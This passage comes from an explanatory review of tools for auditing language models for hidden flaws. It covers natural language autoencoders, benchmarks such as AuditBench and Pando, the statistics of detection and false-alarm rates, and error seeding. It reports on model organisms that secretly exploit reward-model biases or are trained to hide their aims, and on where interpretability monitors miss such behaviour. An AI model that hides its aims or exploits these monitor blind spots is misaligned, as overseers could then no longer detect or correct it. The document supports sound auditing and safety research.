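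Asking the model whether it thought it was in a test might also work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the model might lie, or might infer something from the full transcript that it had not noticed at the time. The verbaliser receives only one activation, so it should be less able to make such inferences.

### The audit with a planted flaw

The NLA's best result on a planted flaw came from the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits the biases of reward models. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the earlier game. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting these biases, not just list its odd habits.

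In a typical successful run where the agent could only talk to the model and use the NLA, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA descriptions linking this to known reward-model biases. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

Some of the conditions favoured the NLA. It read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward model. The auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also added a grading rule so that evidence from a model's internals counted, because they thought the earlier rules gave it too little credit.

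The verbaliser also began as a copy of the flawed model, so it may have known about the invented Oxford study from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the training drew out this hidden knowledge. The clue would be useful to an auditor wherever it came from, but it is unclear how much the verbaliser read from the activation and how much it already knew.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

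A description can help the reconstructor without being true. For example, an NLA could always write "Spanish" when an activation represents Russian, and "Russian" when it represents Spanish. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it recovers every activation as well as before, but a human reader gets the language wrong every time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that consistently relabelling the descriptions leaves every reconstruction score unchanged as long as the reconstructor reverses the relabelling. Even a perfect score therefore can't guarantee that the descriptions are true when read at face value.

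The early training on ordinary summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the NLA evidently doesn't depend much on secret wording. But a plain-English description can still contain details that the reconstructor ignores.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how often this happens in a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, even though the overall reconstruction was good. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score mostly reflects the general subject. The 2% is a lower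 bound because the test is not very sensitive. A claim can also be true even if the reconstructor doesn't use it.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose full content he knew. In all five standard runs, the two halves of the NLA developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of this wording.

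### Longer training and closer tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose. They also combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects in one index, which rose with FVE during training (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). For the four NLAs that Anthropic published, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted.

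Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study includes a description of a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The names in the description were wrong (Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell), but its theme was correct, since the text was about somebody's real name. The researchers advise readers to look for this kind of theme.

The 76% to 93% figures probably overstate the problem for an auditor. Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the text before the activation doesn't support it. A correct report that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" could fail this test, because the plan is not in the text. The descriptions also became more informative during the same training. A language model that read only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

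Bazzani and Mossing tested skills closer to those an auditor needs, using NLAs for Qwen3-8B. In one test, they asked Qwen for the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book or the age of a blogger. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions contained knowledge that Qwen did not use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for this.

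Every skill Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, the NLAs got better at revealing the secret word in Taboo models and at reporting concepts the researchers had injected, but worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method Qwen had used for a math problem. Reconstruction kept improving throughout those 400 rounds. Because a description has limited room, details that help reconstruction may have pushed out details that would help an auditor.

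In another of their tests, a mark identified the right answer in 30 questions, then appeared on a wrong option in a later question. The NLA's description had to show whether this misleading hint had caused Qwen's mistake. Performance did not improve after the first 100 rounds. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, which would also explain why the tools failed in the CHIVE experiments.

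Denamganaï's results suggest another explanation, at least for hints, which is that the NLA descriptions leave out some of the information in the activations. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, a linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors (here, programs that judge statements about a model) recovered little of this information from them. The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, which an auditor would seldom have, but its success still shows that some of the information was in the activations.

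Denamganaï also tested whether monitors could use a description to pick a true account of a conversation from a set of alternatives. He calculated the gain from reading it as

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the monitor's score when it is given a description of a different activation. If the floor is 0.50 and the monitor scores 0.60, the gain is 20%. For Qwen, the gain was 58% to 74% when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. When the alternatives were copies of the true account with one or two details made false, a language model reading the descriptions gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same language model gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

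Auditors often need to make this finer distinction. For example, a description might show that an activation concerns file deletion, but not whether the model thinks it has permission to delete the files. The gain was 19% with an activation oracle in place of the NLA and at most 7% with the logit lens, so the weakness is not limited to NLAs.

### Three attempted repairs

Lek and colleagues changed what the training rewards. The usual method asks the reconstructor for a single best guess. If all activations have length 1 and μ(z) is the average of those that fit a description z, the lowest possible average error is

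2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The average is zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero. The error therefore stays at 2, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful description.

In the Flow-NLA version, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" shows that the original points right, so the word now earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, limited the growth in unsupported claims and produced fewer writing defects. It still rewards descriptions that help predict activations, so a false statement that does this can still earn a reward.

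Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions in the text. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also had a language-model judge reward true claims and penalise false ones. These changes improved results on most of their evaluations, but not those on misleading hints or bloggers' ages. The reward for true claims made claims that could be checked against the text substantially more accurate, though the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge can't check claims about what the model suspects, so the improvement may not extend to the claims that matter most in an audit.

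Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the audited model instead of the NLA. While the model trains, small added classifiers learn to predict chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. On artificial texts, this eliminated the private codes. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a new NLA then stated the chosen facts correctly 44% to 46% of the time, while without RECAP it almost never did. A probe was more useful, separating the NLA's true claims from its false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When Dingeto edited descriptions to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still scored 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP, which is about the same as guessing. The developer has to choose the facts in advance and train the model accordingly, so the method can't help with a flaw nobody has thought of.

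### Are the descriptions useful for generating hypotheses?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then testing them by other means, as they did with the Russian answers. On this view, false details matter less, because a wrong idea will waste some time but a later check will expose it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the NLA was needed to come up with these ideas. They took four of its published case studies, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models, ten times each, for their five best guesses at the cause. Both models had finished training before the NLA study appeared. The table shows how many times out of ten the reported cause was the first guess or among the first three.

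| Behaviour | Reported cause | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training data with translated prompts and untranslated answers | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Ignores a wrong result from a tool | Had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Chose the rhyme before starting the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
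| Repeats a wrong answer after correct working | Had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

Four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have unintentionally included details that gave the causes away. In 2025, researchers had also reported planning in poetry, so Opus 4.5 may have been exposed to that finding. Still, these are the examples used to showcase the NLA, and a developer with three plausible causes for the Russian answers could have searched the training data for each.

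A list of guesses doesn't show which one is right. An NLA could still be valuable if it helped an auditor choose, but it didn't help with a similar task in the CHIVE experiments. The defence is more convincing when nobody has a behaviour to explain yet. In the Haiku audit, the agent could see the chocolate in the recipes, but little in the conversation pointed to reward models, and the NLA supplied that idea. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that such tools could scan large numbers of transcripts for anything unusual. The computation required limits this for now. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging activations over a stretch of text. This made invented records easier to detect but hid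 the Taboo models' secret word, which shows up mainly at the start of an answer.

Anthropic's score for test awareness needs a different defence, because the auditors already suspect that the model recognises tests and are using the tools to produce a measurement, such as 43%. To score 6 or higher, a transcript must contain readings that connect the model's awareness to one of its choices. In the CHIVE experiments, the NLA's descriptions almost never stated such a connection, even where one existed. Those experiments used much smaller models, and Anthropic's investigator may combine several tools. But the card's readers still need to know how often the method finds a connection where none exists. The 4% noise floor doesn't measure this, because it concerns only whether a description refers to a test.

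## What a benchmark result should do to an auditor's confidence

An auditor has to judge her tools by their results on models with planted bugs, because nobody can count the flaws those tools miss in a new model. Suppose she wants to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for hidden behaviour in a language model, but reads that SAEs added little in *AuditBench* and nothing in *Pando*. Should she leave the SAE out of her audit?

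### From failure to distrust

The argument for leaving it out has three premises:

1. The planted bugs were no harder to find than the bugs in a real model.
2. The investigators in the test used the tool competently.
3. A real audit needs the ability that the test measured.

If all three are true, the tool will probably fail in a real audit too.

The first premise is plausible for most benchmarks. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans as strong associations, so trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs. They are still unsure how much a failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. The ease of the task can't justify this caution, because failing an easy test counts against a tool more than failing a hard one does. But they also note that they used only 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey, and these limitations can justify it.

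Some language-model benchmarks may be harder than a real audit in one respect. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, whereas developers don't normally train a model to conceal an accidental flaw. A tool's failure on the models least likely to confess is therefore weak evidence that it would miss ordinary flattery, which users may notice on their own, and better evidence that it would miss the aims of a model that hides them.

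The second premise can fail badly. In *AuditBench*, text completion helped the agent only when a helper model wrote the prompts. Anyone who tested only the version without the helper would have concluded that text completion was useless. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the white-box tools' raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, and that the SAE and the activation oracle needed several stages of filtering. More work might have improved both tools further.

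Researchers can test whether a tool failed because it was used poorly. Karvonen and colleagues varied how many times the predictor could consult each tool and how many readings it received. The tools changed the predictor's score by −0.012 to +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Zhong and colleagues removed the agent and measured how well each tool's scores separated the facts in a hidden rule from other facts. RelP and the gradient scored above 0.79, while the SAE scored about 0.50, which is chance. A more capable agent could have done little with those SAE scores, although it might have got more from the features behind them.

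A failure is also evidence only against the version of the tool that was tested. *AuditBench* did not include natural language autoencoders, for example, so its results are not evidence against them. But newer tools aren't necessarily better, and these autoencoders did not help in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues.

The third premise depends on what the auditor wants from the tool. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools help an agent judge a proposed cause. They defend this choice by predicting that a frontier model can nearly always produce the approximate cause of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, which makes choosing among the guesses an important skill. If they are right, their result is a serious objection to using these tools to explain a behaviour somebody has already noticed, but a weaker objection to running them over thousands of transcripts in search of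 something odd.

The auditor's SAE has done poorly in three quite different tests, but a different limitation of each test could explain the result. In *AuditBench*, a small model may have used the SAE badly. In *Pando*, a stronger model read its output, but the SAE came from an ordinary Gemma model that had never learned the hidden rules. Karvonen and colleagues used natural behaviours and an even stronger agent, but tested only judgements about causes. All three explanations could be true, but that is less likely than any one of them being true. The auditor would be right to try other tools first. She needn't rule the SAE out, because it did help the *AuditBench* agent find the bias against AI laws.

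### From success to trust

Now suppose a tool does well. To rely on it, the auditor needs a different set of premises:

1. The planted bugs were no easier to find than real ones.
2. The investigators succeeded because of the tool.
3. The tool seldom points to flaws in sound models.
4. The auditor will have everything the investigators had.

The first is doubtful, since Szablewski and colleagues found that what interpretability tools reveal about a model organism depends strongly on how it was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of training can create false confidence. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor can't tell which rate to expect unless she knows which group her model resembles.

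The second premise fails if asking the model better questions would have revealed the flaw without the tool, or if the tool was built using the answer, like the SAE that researchers trained on documents about the invented Oxford study. The fourth premise often fails too, because benchmark tests can supply help that a real auditor may not have. Casper and colleagues gave every synthesis method the trojan's target class, and Denain and Steinhardt had 12 clean networks for comparison.

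Success and failure on a benchmark are not equally informative about a tool. If the planted bugs were easy to find, a failure is stronger evidence against the tool and a success is weaker evidence for it. If the investigators were unskilled, a failure may be their fault, but a success is stronger evidence for the tool. A single success also proves that the tool can help someone find some flaw, while no number of failures proves that it can't.

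How the auditor plans to use the tool also matters. If she uses it only to find leads, she can check each one by experiment, so one or two good results may be reason enough to try it. If she wants to tell a hospital or a regulator that she found nothing, she has no lead to check, so she needs to know how often the tool misses flaws.

### What a clean result and an alarm are worth

Let p be the chance that a model has the flaw before the audit, d the share of flawed models the audit detects, and a the share of sound models about which it raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a flaw after each result:

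after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

after an alarm = pd / [pd + (1 − p)a]

Suppose that 10% of models have the flaw and that the audit wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. *AuditBench* gives detection rates (d) of 58% for its best tool and 22% for its worst. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. An audit with the best tool catches 58 of the flawed models and wrongly flags 90 sound ones, so 39% of its 148 alarms are correct. Of the 852 models it passes, 42 are flawed, or about 5%.

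The weaker audit catches 22 flawed models and raises 90 false alarms, so only 20% of its alarms are correct. About 9% of the models it passes are flawed, compared with a 10% chance of a flaw before the audit, so a clean result should hardly change anyone's mind.

The table adds two other false-alarm rates for the better audit.

| Flaws detected | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
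|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 10% | 5% | 39% |
| 22% | 10% | 9% | 20% |
| 58% | 1% | 5% | 87% |
| 58% | 50% | 9% | 11% |

An alarm from the better audit is strong evidence of a flaw when false alarms are rare, and nearly worthless when they are common. How much a clean result should reassure an auditor depends more on the detection rate, and cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% makes little difference.

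Both of the 10% figures are assumptions. The first depends on what counts as a flaw. Nearly every language model flatters someone occasionally, but secret loyalty to a government is presumably rare. If 1% of models had the flaw, an alarm from the better audit would raise the chance that a model has it to just 5.5%.

The false-alarm rate is harder to justify, because many benchmarks, including *AuditBench* and *Pando*, have no clean models to measure it on. The *AuditBench* agent also has to submit ten guesses whatever it finds, so it would raise a false alarm on every clean model. The assumed 10% therefore applies to an auditor who tests the guesses and reports only those that pass. Her tests might also reject some correct guesses, which would lower the detection rate below 58%.

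Where researchers included clean models, the false-alarm rate was sometimes far above 10%. Liu and Yang's auditor found the planted flaw in 96% of its runs on flawed stroke models, but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean ones. If any listed problem counts as an alarm, an alarm would raise the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to only about 11% before anyone checked the list.

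Repeating the audit may not help much, because a tool may miss the same flaw every time, as Liu and Yang's auditor did with one of the stroke models. If the better audit's misses were independent, two clean results would lower the chance of a flaw to about 2%.

Nobody has measured these rates for a deployed frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes interpretability techniques as unreliable and concludes that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. An auditor can use the calculation to see which missing number matters most, but shouldn't present the result as a measured risk.

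### Planted errors in ordinary software

Software engineers have planted bugs since the 1970s, a practice called error seeding or fault seeding. Gerald Weinberg suggested it in 1970 as a way to train and assess programmers. He borrowed the idea from radar stations, where a system added fake aircraft to the screen to keep operators alert and to measure how many they caught. Harlan Mills then used seeding to estimate how many real bugs remain in a program.

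The estimate assumes that testers find the same share of planted and natural bugs:

total natural bugs ≈ natural bugs found × (bugs planted / planted bugs found)

If testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 natural ones, the program had about 40 natural bugs, so about ten remain. An auditor would find such an estimate very useful for a language model.

The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) explains the weakness with an example about counting fish. Biologists release 1,000 tagged chub into a lake, and anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, which suggests the lake has about 6,000 untagged chub. The same calculation works for trout only if trout are as easy to catch as chub. It also fails if the anglers use special bait for chub. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they adjust a tool until it finds the bugs they planted.

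Evidence is mixed on whether planted software bugs are as hard to find as natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes tests on 17 Pascal programs that different programmers wrote for the same task. Researchers made 408 versions with one planted error each and measured how long each version took to fail. Planted and natural errors were about equally hard to find overall, but the difficulty of individual errors varied widely. Occasionally a planted error corrected a natural one.

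Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, got a much worse result with fuzzers, programs that try huge numbers of altered inputs to make software crash. They ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time. In one version of tcpdump, which analyses network traffic, the fuzzers found 59 of 76 planted bugs but none of the 28 publicly reported vulnerabilities. Mills's formula would therefore estimate that tcpdump had no natural bugs. Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted bugs were too close to the parts of the program that fuzzers reach most easily.

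Neural networks break more of the method's assumptions:

- **Equal difficulty.** *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that faults injected into a neural network are as hard to find as its true faults. There is no accepted answer.
- **Separate faults.** A programmer can change one line and leave the rest alone. Training a flaw into a network changes many weights at once and may damage unrelated abilities, which is why Wang and colleagues require a model organism to remain about as capable as the original.
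- **Countable faults.** A crash is easy to recognise and count. It is much less clear whether flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes are one flaw or two.
- **A shared test.** Mills's formula needs planted and natural bugs in the same program, found by the same testers. *AuditBench* counts only the planted behaviour, so it provides no count of natural flaws to scale up.

Despite these problems, error seeding has a more modest use in testing the auditors themselves. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) reports that, in practice, people use the Mills model to check how well experts test a program's security. An AI developer could do the same by giving auditors several copies of its model. A third party would plant flaws in some copies and train the others on harmless data for the same length of time, so that the auditors couldn't identify the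 flawed copies by signs of recent training alone. This would measure the auditors' detection and false-alarm rates on something close to the model they have to judge, though it wouldn't reveal how many natural flaws that model has.

### What an audit report needs to state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to cover its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could reproduce the key steps. When an audit relies on an interpretability tool, readers need more information than this to judge its conclusions.

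The audit report should state which version of the model the auditors examined, whether they could read its activations or train it, how long they had, and what access the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to verify that this version matches the one in use. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a clean result means that the tool found nothing or that the auditors could hardly use it.

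The **baseline** is what comparable investigators found without the tool, given the same time and number of queries. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) examined two ways of explaining language models that looked plausible under standard tests, but added controls undermined the assumptions behind both. An audit could add a control by giving some investigators the tool's readings from a different model without telling them. If their reports are as confident as those of investigators who got the real readings, the real readings contributed little.

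Results on planted flaws should come from a model as similar as possible to the audited one, ideally a copy of it. Auditors should report how the flaws were planted and give a separate result for each kind of flaw, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind. They must not have used the same flaws to adjust their tools.

Auditors need to know how many clean models a **false-alarm rate** is based on. A tool that raises false alarms on 26% of clean models would still raise none in a test of ten about one time in 20. It takes about 30 clean models without an alarm to make a rate of 10% similarly implausible. An unmodified copy of the developer's model may also have natural flaws, so auditors have to investigate an alarm before they count it as false.

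Finally, an auditor should **confirm each reported flaw with an experiment** that doesn't rely on the tool. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article, and a unit in the network that seems to cause this. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, the unit could represent either "doctor" or "male", and only a "doctor" unit would show that the model infers gender from the profession. Testing sentences about female doctors and male nurses could show which one the unit represents.

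Before testing a claim, auditors should write down the experiment and the result that would refute it. They should also report the claims that failed. No such experiment exists when an audit finds no problems, so the reader has to rely on the detection rate. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change. For example, a detection rate measured on copies of one version of a model may not apply after the developer trains the model further.
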